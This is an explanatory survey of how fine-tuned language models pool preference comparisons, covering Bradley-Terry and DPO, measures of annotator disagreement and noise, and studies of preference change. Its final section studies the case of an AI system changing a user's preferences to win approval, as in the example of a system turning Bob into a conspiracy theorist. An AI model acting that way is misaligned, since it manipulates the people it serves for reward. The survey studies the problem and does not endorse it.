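# Representing conflicting and changing individual preferences in fine-tuned language models

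## Why pooled preference data hides disagreement and change

A large language model learns language by predicting text from a very large corpus. To make it a good assistant, developers then train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape how it answers, a step called fine-tuning. Much of the data for this step comes from people who read two candidate answers and pick one. People disagree about which answer is better, and the same person may choose differently a few months later. Developers nonetheless tend to use pooled training, which merges everyone's choices into one dataset and treats them as if they came from one person whose preferences never change. The model is therefore trained towards a single set of preferences, even though the people behind the data had several.

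### How a model learns from comparisons

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Somebody has to write those examples, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. So after SFT, developers usually collect preference comparisons, each a record that a person preferred one of two responses to the same prompt.

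A comparison shows which response won, without showing by how much. To get from wins to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, and $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$. The reward $r$ represents how much a person would like a response. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the reward for $A$ minus the reward for $B$ into the probability that the person prefers $A$. This probability is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

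A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to produce these scores. Developers adjust it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best language model under that penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, so the prompt term cancels. What remains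 is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $s$ is the reward implied by the model's probabilities, without the prompt term. The model being trained, which has adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen starting model assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The fraction therefore measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is tied to its starting point, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the comparisons. Each training step makes winning responses more likely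 and losing ones less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Developers often fine-tune models with low-rank adapters, a technique introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, built as the product of two thin matrices. Because adapters are small and the base model doesn't change, one server can hold many adapters at once, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out. This makes it practical to give different users separate versions of the model.

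Neither formula includes a variable for who made the choice or when. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how the user is left out. The raw data consist of a prompt, a winning response, a losing response and a user $u$, but the usual procedure drops $u$ and trains a reward $r(x,y)$ instead of a personalized reward $r(x,y,u)$.

### One count, three histories

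Suppose a dataset holds 100 comparisons between the same two responses, and A wins 70 of them. Write $d$ for the reward gap in favour of A. Under Bradley-Terry the probability of the whole record is proportional to $\sigma(d)^{70}\,(1-\sigma(d))^{30}$, which is largest when $\sigma(d) = 0.70$. That gives

$$d = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85.$$

DPO settles on the same gap but stores it in the language model's own probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by about 4,800 (70/30 raised to the tenth power), so B all but disappears from the output even though it received three choices in ten. Some pipelines discard the minority choices before training. Dong and colleagues describe the common practice of taking a majority vote first, which would reduce these hundred choices to one record in which A beat B.

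Three quite different histories could have produced the count.

Perhaps 70 users firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. A good model should then give A to the 70 and B to the 30, and when it can't tell which group a user is in, it might ask or offer both. The gap of 0.85 describes none of these hundred people. *PEBS* (2026) explains this general problem with pooling in terms of raters: the reward model fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator. The count also doesn't measure how much each side cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly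 hurts the poorer students.

The hundred choices could also all have come from one user, who chose A seventy times and then switched to B for the last thirty. If the user's preference has really changed, and the change is one the model should follow, the model should now answer B. A model trained on the pooled choices will keep answering A until the Bs outnumber the As, which takes another forty-one choices of B in a row.

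The remaining possibility is that everyone prefers A but chooses wrongly 30% of the time, through haste or misreading. The model should then give everyone A, and pooled training teaches it to. This is the only one of the three histories that fits the pooled Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a single set of rewards and some noise in people's choices.

A developer cannot tell from the fit that they have assumed the wrong history. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest match, within the Bradley-Terry family, to the preference probabilities in the data. With a single pair of responses the match is perfect, since A won 70% of the comparisons and the trained model predicts 70%. More anonymous comparisons of the same kind would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

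Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this formally in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* A choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, and $m$ is the average score a person would get if asked the question many times. The average of $m$ over the population, $\mu$, is 0.40 for a 70/30 split. The variance of $m$ across people, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement. If 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, $\tau$ is $1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$. If everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time, everyone has the same $m$ and $\tau$ is 0. The paper shows that anonymous two-way choices determine $\mu$ exactly but are compatible with every value of $\tau$ possible for that $\mu$. Any test that uses only these choices to tell the two populations apart will therefore be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

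Their model also allows for a case that the three histories leave out, in which some annotators have no preference. Suppose 40 people prefer A, and the other 60 have no preference but must choose, so they effectively choose at random. About 30 of the 60 pick A, and the count is again 70 to 30. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often don't represent genuine preferences. A "no preference" button would reveal such cases directly.

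### Three kinds of conflict and change

Disagreement in pooled data can have several real sources besides error, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar kind of conflict is between users who want different answers to the same question and would go on wanting them. Dong and colleagues note that when all users prefer the same response, ordinary training captures that preference and personalization adds nothing. Lasting disagreement does not always reflect different values. Saravanan and colleagues caution that $\tau$ would also pick up annotators who consistently read the instructions differently from one another.

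One person's own values can also conflict. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. This behaviour suggests that the user wants solutions, but hints would better serve their goal of learning. The user wants both at the same time. A single score handles such cases badly, and sometimes cannot represent them at all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that loop, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C.

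What a person or a population prefers can change over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list causes that include new information, social influence and cultural trends. They also observe that standard methods give outdated choices as much weight as recent ones and treat the shift as label noise. Their remedy starts by letting the reward depend on time, $r(x,y,t)$, so that the same response can receive a higher reward in one month than in another. But preference data also contains real noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that people changed their answer to a repeated question about 6–20% of the time, so a single reversal is weak evidence that a preference has changed.

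### The records that would tell them apart

The missing information is mundane: who chose, when, and what the same person said when asked again.

| What the developer records | 70 users prefer A, 30 prefer B | One user switches from A to B | Everyone prefers A, errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |
| Dates | As and Bs mixed throughout | 70 As, then 30 Bs | As and Bs mixed throughout |
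| Same user, same question, twice in one sitting | Same answer | Same answer | Answers differ 42% of the time |
| Same user, same question, over months | Each user keeps to one side | One user on both sides, in sequence | Every user on both sides, in no order |

The 42% is the chance that exactly one of two independent answers is an error, $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$. Two different people in the divided population also disagree 42% of the time, but one person asked twice always gives the same answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with himself, always equals $\tau/2$. This difference is 0.42 for the divided population and 0 for the error-prone one, so a modest number of repeated questions is enough to tell the two populations apart, which is impossible with any number of anonymous choices.

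Their proof assumes that each person's preferences stay the same, however, so it fails when someone changes their mind. Two answers drawn at random from the record of the user who switched also differ about 42% of the time. Without dates, that user looks careless. If the answers are dated, we can see that the user almost certainly changed their mind, because if the thirty Bs were scattered errors, the chance of all of them falling at the end would be about one in $3 \times 10^{25}$.

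Dates also mislead if the data doesn't identify users. If users who prefer B join a service late, the recorded preferences shift from A to B even though no one has changed their mind. Son and colleagues count a changing audience among the causes of shifting preferences, which is reasonable for a population but wrong for any one member of it. Identifying users adds little if each person gives only one answer, because the data still only shows how many people chose each option.

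None of these records resolves a conflict within one person, who may choose A and B in the same week and mean both. It helps to note which value mattered most at the time, for instance in a preference description, which is text given to the model describing what the user values, such as "avoids risk".

*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few public datasets have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's label. PRISM, a well-known collection of conversations, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides averaged scores without annotator identities.

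When privacy or cost prevents tracking who made each choice, response times may recover some of the information lost by pooling. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. Weighting each choice by its timing makes it possible to estimate the population's average preference even when each anonymous person answers only once. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this average can't be learned from choices alone. The method would reveal whether thirty people who strongly prefer B outweigh seventy who mildly favour A. It would not reveal which users want B, and it assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The real-world test used choices between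 immediate and delayed rewards, not language model responses.

### From one shared target to personal ones

The practice of training toward a single set of preferences predates large language models. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that the field often assumed preferences to be stable, universal and objective. Most of the work they covered from 2014 to 2019 targeted preferences that researchers assumed everyone shared, such as natural word order. Some researchers in those years adapted translation systems or shopping assistants to individuals, and others acknowledged that feedback was noisy but still tried to extract one unified preference from it. Researchers then brought the shared target to large language models through RLHF. At the end of 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues grouped what pooled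 data omits under the term "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but never reaches the reward model, including who the person is, the date, and the criterion the person had in mind. They also proved that pooled training combines these hidden differences as a voting rule would.

By 2025 researchers were restoring the information that pooling removes about who holds a preference and when. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods of learning personal preferences, and Son and colleagues added the date to DPO. Research on differences between people has advanced faster than research on change over time. In their 2026 survey, Ziems and colleagues describe personalization as an established line of work with several families of methods, but they find that current approaches still treat it as a static task and that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for tracking a user's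 preferences over the long term.

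## Measuring disagreement, change and noise in the data

Real preference data usually contains a mix of lasting disagreement, changes of mind and careless answers. A developer needs a rough estimate of each before choosing a training method, because all three limit how much a method can improve the model. The calculations are short, and most of the work is collecting the right records.

### What to collect

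Each preference comparison should carry a user identifier as well as a date, because dates alone can't distinguish changes in individual users from changes in who the users are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzes two large collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and Bing Copilot. Overall use of the chatbots changed markedly over the study period, mostly because new users had different habits, while individual users changed comparatively little.

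The developer should also ask some questions more than once, both within a session and in later sessions. These repeats measure response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently the second time. The main risk is that people remember their first answer and repeat it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows one way to reduce this risk. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to catch anyone who wasn't reading. The repeated ratings differed from the first ones by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, though similarity is a more factual matter than preference.

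Repeating the exact text doesn't show whether an annotator's ratings change with the wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. So a few of the repeats should be paraphrases.

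### How much users disagree

Dong and colleagues use three measures of disagreement in a dataset. The first is the share of comparisons that are contested, meaning at least one user differs from the others. The second is the share on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. The third is each user's majority-vote accuracy, which is how often the majority's choice matches the user's. A minority user is one whose majority-vote accuracy is below 50%.

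Dong and colleagues report these figures for three datasets. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. For TL;DR, in which human annotators choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, they kept the five most active annotators. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users.

| Dataset | Users | Samples | Contested | At least 30% dissent | Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | Consistency of each user |
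|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect, because simulated |
| TL;DR | 5 | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect, because simulated |

In PersonalLLM, the eight users disagree on most comparisons, but few votes are close, and typically only one or two users differ from the rest. The majority vote matches one user's preference in only 33% of comparisons, so a model that follows the majority would be wrong for this user about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't show in accuracy averaged over all eight users.

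P-SOUPS has no minority users by the 50% definition, yet the majority vote predicts each user's preferences only slightly better than chance. The definition identifies users who disagree with a group that mostly agrees, but it misses populations with no such consensus, so the developer should read the minority-user count alongside the other two figures.

TL;DR is the only one of the three with real people. Its figures look like moderate disagreement, but they are also almost exactly what noise would produce. Suppose that the five annotators have identical tastes and all judge every pair. If half the pairs have an obvious winner and the other half are so close that everyone picks at random, 47% of pairs would be contested, 31% would have at least 30% dissent, and the majority vote would match each annotator 84% of the time. The three figures therefore can't rule out that the annotators share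 the same tastes, and the annotators' consistency is unknown.

Two details of the calculation matter when there are few users. First, the contested share rises with the number of users even if their behaviour stays the same. If everyone agrees but errs 10% of the time, at least one user will dissent on 41% of comparisons with five users and on 57% with eight. This makes contested shares hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of users. Second, counting a user's own vote towards the majority inflates that user's majority-vote accuracy. Five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time. Using the majority of the other users is safer.

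### The accuracy ceiling

Noise limits how accurately any model can predict a person. If a user gives their usual answer to a certain question 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer is right 85% of the time. No other fixed prediction, or fixed mix of predictions, can do better, however much data the developer collects. The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average, over its questions, of how often users give their usual answer.

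Researchers usually measure consistency by asking a question twice and counting how often the answers match. This retest rate is lower than the ceiling, because either of the two answers may be the unusual one. For the user above it is

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745.$$

A model could therefore predict this user's answers better than the user's own second answers do. In general, if a person's preferences stay the same and their retest rate on two-option questions is $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$. The ceiling equals the upper value when all the questions are equally hard, and the lower value when every question is either certain or a coin toss.

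*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured retest rates on chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the overall figure could be off by ten points or more in either direction, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. If the 68% figure is accurate, the ceiling on accuracy is somewhere between 68% and 80%. A reward model trained only on the strong preferences predicted 72.8% of them correctly. That is almost the same as their retest rate, but the model may still have room to improve because the ceiling for those comparisons could be about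 85%.

Some of this noise appears within minutes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026), people talked to four models side by side, then rated each one and ranked all four. The highest-rated model came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time.

The ceiling is the upper of two bounds on what Dong and colleagues call the room for personalization. It measures how consistent individual users are, while the lower bound is the accuracy of a single model that treats all users alike. Personalization can improve accuracy by at most the difference, so it can help only when users disagree with one another but are individually consistent. The difference is small when users agree with one another, because the shared model is already close to the ceiling, or when they contradict themselves, because that lowers the ceiling.

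In P-SOUPS, where the simulated users never contradict themselves, personalization could improve on the majority vote by 41 to 49 points. The possible gain on TL;DR is far smaller. Dong and colleagues guess that human consistency does not exceed 0.9, which would limit the gain to between 3 and 9 points for each annotator. They base that guess on reliability scores for surveys, which do not measure how often people repeat the same choice, so it is only a rough guide. Consistent with these estimates, personalization helped most on P-SOUPS and least on TL;DR when they compared training methods.

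A study with real people, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), gives a firmer estimate. The researchers asked 1,052 American adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. People repeated their answer 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, so predictions could improve by at least 20 points. A language model that read each person's interview transcript and other survey answers reached 72.8%, and a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. These models closed about two thirds and four fifths, respectively, of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and the retest rate. The same calculation works for comparisons between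 chatbot responses, though these differ from survey questions.

Researchers on recommender systems call the performance ceiling the "magic barrier". *Understand your Users* (2025) traces the idea to the observation that recommenders stop improving at some point because users' ratings are noisy. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) found in simulations that a fixed difference between two systems becomes harder to detect as both approach the barrier. A developer comparing two personalization methods near the barrier should therefore expect which one scores higher to change from one test to the next.

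The ceiling applies only to fixed predictions. In the earlier example, the user chose A seventy times and then B thirty times. A fixed prediction can be right at most 70% of the time, but a model that switched to B at the right moment could be right every time.

### How choices vary over days

Keswani and colleagues studied this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only kidney available for transplant. Each comparison described the patients by eight attributes, such as years on the waiting list, life years gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five sessions.

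Each session had 60 comparisons, took about 22 minutes and came roughly two days after the previous one. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each participant saw each of them six to ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the position of the patients each time to keep participants from recognizing the repeated comparisons. In two of the six, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two attributes favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, which were the hardest, four attributes favoured each patient.

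For each repeated comparison, the researchers calculated the participant's response stability:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant chose their more usual patient}}{\text{times the participant saw the comparison}}$$

This measure runs from 0.5, for someone who chose each patient equally often, to 1. Response instability is 1 minus this value. Average instability, the 6–20% mentioned earlier, was lowest on the easy comparisons. In an earlier, smaller study on kidney allocation, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated scenario the same way each time.

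These percentages count departures from a person's usual answer, so they are smaller than retest figures for the same behaviour. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives two different answers to a repeated question 32% of the time. That matches the 68% retest agreement rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so the chatbot users were about as unstable as the kidney participants were on the harder cases. Response stability also overstates the stability of the least stable people when there are few repeats. A participant who answered six repeats by tossing a coin would score 0.66 on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

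Keswani and colleagues examined which factors were associated with instability. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's other answers and measured how close the two patients' scores were. Participants were less stable when the scores were close. They were also less stable if they weighed many attributes and, to a modest degree, if they took longer to decide. The researchers conclude that instability is more than random noise. The link with close scores is weak support for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals when scores are close, even if the person's preferences never change.

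Their second measure, model stability, looks for changes in how a person decides. For each participant, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

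Models were less stable between sessions that were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of how someone weighs eight attributes, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if their preferences hadn't changed. This noise probably helps explain why participants with unstable answers tended to have unstable models (a correlation of 0.65). It explains the decline over time less well, since it should be about the same after two days as after eight.

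The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Group | Participants | What the researchers observed | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Few attributes at the start, fewer later | Growing reliance on the most important attribute |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | More attributes at the start, fewer later | The same narrowing from a more complex start |
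| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Many attributes throughout | Little lasting change, with answers that vary because many considerations compete |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | The most attributes, with shifting importance, and faster decisions than the group above | Judging each case afresh, or answering partly at random |

The mechanisms are guesses based on patterns in the choices. Participants in the first two groups may have narrowed their attention because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone. The evidence that the attributes' importance shifted in the last group is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report that their measure of this change rose strongly from session to session, but the measure is a running total, so it can only rise.

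### What instability does to learned models

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the participants' choices. When each participant had a separate neural network, the average error rate was 0.16 higher in the group with unstable answers and an unstable model than in the group that was stable on both. The other two groups fell in between.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The pooled model had a higher error rate than the individual networks in all four groups, but the gap narrowed because the increase was largest for the stable participants. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so its overall error is weak evidence of what pooled fine-tuning would achieve today.

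The accuracy ceiling could account for much of the 0.16 difference in error. If people in the most stable group depart from their usual answers 4% of the time and people in the least stable group 20%, even perfect models of both groups would differ in error by 0.16. A developer who finds that a method works worse for some users should check how consistent those users' answers are before blaming the method.

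Finally, the researchers trained individual networks on a single session and tested them on later sessions. For the least stable group, the error rate grew with the number of comparisons since training. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and narrowly missed significance for the second. The increase was smaller in the other groups. Since noise alone would leave the error rate flat, this is some of the study's better evidence that people's preferences were changing. But the study was short. Participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and none took much more than two weeks. They were also members of the public judging hypothetical patients, so the exact figures may not apply to choices between chatbot responses.

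### Separating change from noise

Repeats within a session and repeats across sessions allow a more direct test. Suppose a user chooses A with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in a later one. Let $D_{\text{within}}$ be the chance that two answers from the same session differ, averaged over the two sessions, and $D_{\text{between}}$ the chance that an answer from one session differs from an answer from the other. If the answers are independent, then

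$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

Consider a user who chooses A 90% of the time in one session and 40% of the time in a later one. Two answers from the same session differ 18% of the time in the first session and 48% in the second, an average of 33%. Two answers from different sessions differ 58% of the time. The gap between 58% and 33% is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 change in the user's probability of choosing A. If a user is careless but their preferences don't change, the same-session and different-session rates are equal, however high they are.

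This applies to dates the comparison that Saravanan and colleagues make between people. Because it squares each user's change, it detects change even if half the users move towards A and half towards B, which would leave the population's totals unchanged. Squaring also makes small changes hard to detect. A drop from 80% to 70% adds only one percentage point, so detecting it would take thousands of repeats. If people remember their answers within a session, $D_{\text{within}}$ comes out too low and the developer sees change where there is none. Delays and shuffled layouts help with this too.

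Keswani and colleagues collected the answers this test needs, since every repeated comparison appeared twice per session, but their measure of response stability combines all the repeats. They have released their data, so other researchers could run the test.

Removing the annotators who produce the most noise can also shift a dataset's overall judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. But the filtered dataset would still lean towards stricter judgments, and so would a model trained on it.

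The same paper shows that some contradictory ratings are more informative than others. Some PRISM participants had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% concerned content on which nobody would have a real preference, such as a chatbot's greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 32% involved competing considerations. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Developers can discard the first kind of rating because it carries no information about the person's values, but the second kind carries some, and deleting it would remove people who see both sides of a question.

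### Evidence from longer studies

Several recent studies have followed people for longer than Keswani and colleagues did. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences in areas such as food, planning and risk. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated those six again two weeks later. Of the 470 planned events that had taken place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large shift, which Li and colleagues define as two to five of the six ratings moving by three points or more.

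The figure depends heavily on that definition. With a threshold of one point, 70% of events would count, and with four points, 7% would. Some of the change in ratings must be noise, and the analysis has no baseline to subtract. The participants' cancelled plans could supply one, because an event that never happened can't have changed the ratings, but Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate. The sample was also unusual, with all but one of the participants under 40 and 87% working in data annotation or AI training.

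*PRISM-X* covered a much longer period and found more stability. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 people who had described in late 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. Over that period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. When shown their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Asking people whether they stand by their own words probably encourages them to say yes, and 47% edited the text, though mostly in small ways. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

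These results are compatible with the instability that other researchers found over a few days. Someone can want honest, concise answers for two years and still waver between two particular answers that are both fairly honest and concise. Stored descriptions of preferences should therefore stay accurate longer than the individual comparisons behind them. But they are too general to replace the comparisons, because two people who write the same description may still choose differently.

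Using AI can change what people prefer. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. The researchers asked participants right after the conversation and note that the effect might have been temporary, so they ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which participants talked to an AI every day.

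Another month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), shows how a preference can fade with exposure. Its 1,996 participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was in each conversation. At first they were drawn to models that tried to form a relationship with them, but the appeal declined over the weeks. The researchers conclude that short-term ratings like those developers use for training overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour. Repeating a question within the same week would probably miss such a decline, so some repeats should come a month or more after the first answer.

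## Deciding which changes of preference a model should follow

A developer who has established that a user's choices changed still has to decide whether the model should change with them. Maria, an imaginary participant in the kidney experiment, weighs most of the patients' attributes in her first session and gives a kidney to a patient with three dependents rather than to one who would gain more years of life. By the fifth session she looks at little besides life years and chooses the other patient. Like the participants whose attention narrowed in the study by Keswani and colleagues, she may be tired, or she may have worked out what matters most to her. The model should follow her first session if she is tired and her last if her view has settled.

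### Four possible targets

The latest preference is the natural default because it is Maria's current view and people are entitled to change their minds. But if she is tired when she gives her latest answers, the model will learn from her least careful ones.

Maria's earlier preference has the advantage that she formed it while she was fresh and looking at everything. People sometimes ask for an earlier preference to override later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that always followed the latest preference would make such commitments impossible. But always following the earliest would ignore what people learn from experience, and Maria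 may have learned from her first session, which was her first attempt at allocating kidneys.

Averaging Maria's preferences across sessions is sensible if the sessions differ only through noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If she has changed her mind, the average describes her at most briefly, while her view is changing. Suppose the reward gap is 1 in favour of the patient with dependents in the first session, and 1 in favour of the other patient in the last. Under Bradley-Terry, Maria chooses the patient with dependents 73% of the time at the start and 27% of the time at the end. The average gap is 0, so a model trained on the average is equally likely to favour either patient.

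The remaining candidate is what Maria would endorse on reflection, after a rest and with all the attributes in front of her. This is the most attractive target in principle because it allows for learning and excludes fatigue, but nobody can observe it directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines reflective endorsement as a limit on how dissatisfied a person would be when judging the whole interaction by the preferences they have at the end. The result then depends on when the developer asks, and a system could win a person's approval by changing their preferences. Kanwal and Tran add a separate limit on how far and how fast a system may move preferences compared with some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They leave open how to measure any of this, so their proposal is a framework and not yet a training method.

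*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical approximation. When its tool, BITE, detects a later event that may be related to a response, it asks the user to evaluate that response again. For example, someone who liked a draft letter of complaint could judge it again once the company had replied. The event only prompts the new evaluation, and doesn't prove that the user acted on the response.

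### When the model can change the preference

Maria's preferences changed without any AI system trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues ask what happens when an AI system's own actions can change the user's preferences.

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that the system tries to maximize. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

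$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The new element, $\theta$, is the user's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, such as beliefs and emotions. $\Theta$ is the set of all cognitive states the user could reach. Because $\theta$ appears in the transition rule, an action can change how the user will evaluate later actions.

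Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob rates each showing at −100 and the converted Bob rates it at +100. Take doing nothing as worth 0. Over $H$ steps, the total reward for showing Bob a conspiracy theory every time depends on whose ratings count:

| Ratings that count | Total reward | When converting Bob beats doing nothing |
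|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | $-100 + 100(H-1)$ | From three steps onwards |
| Bob's at the end | $100H$ | From the first step |
| Bob's at the start | $-100H$ | Never |

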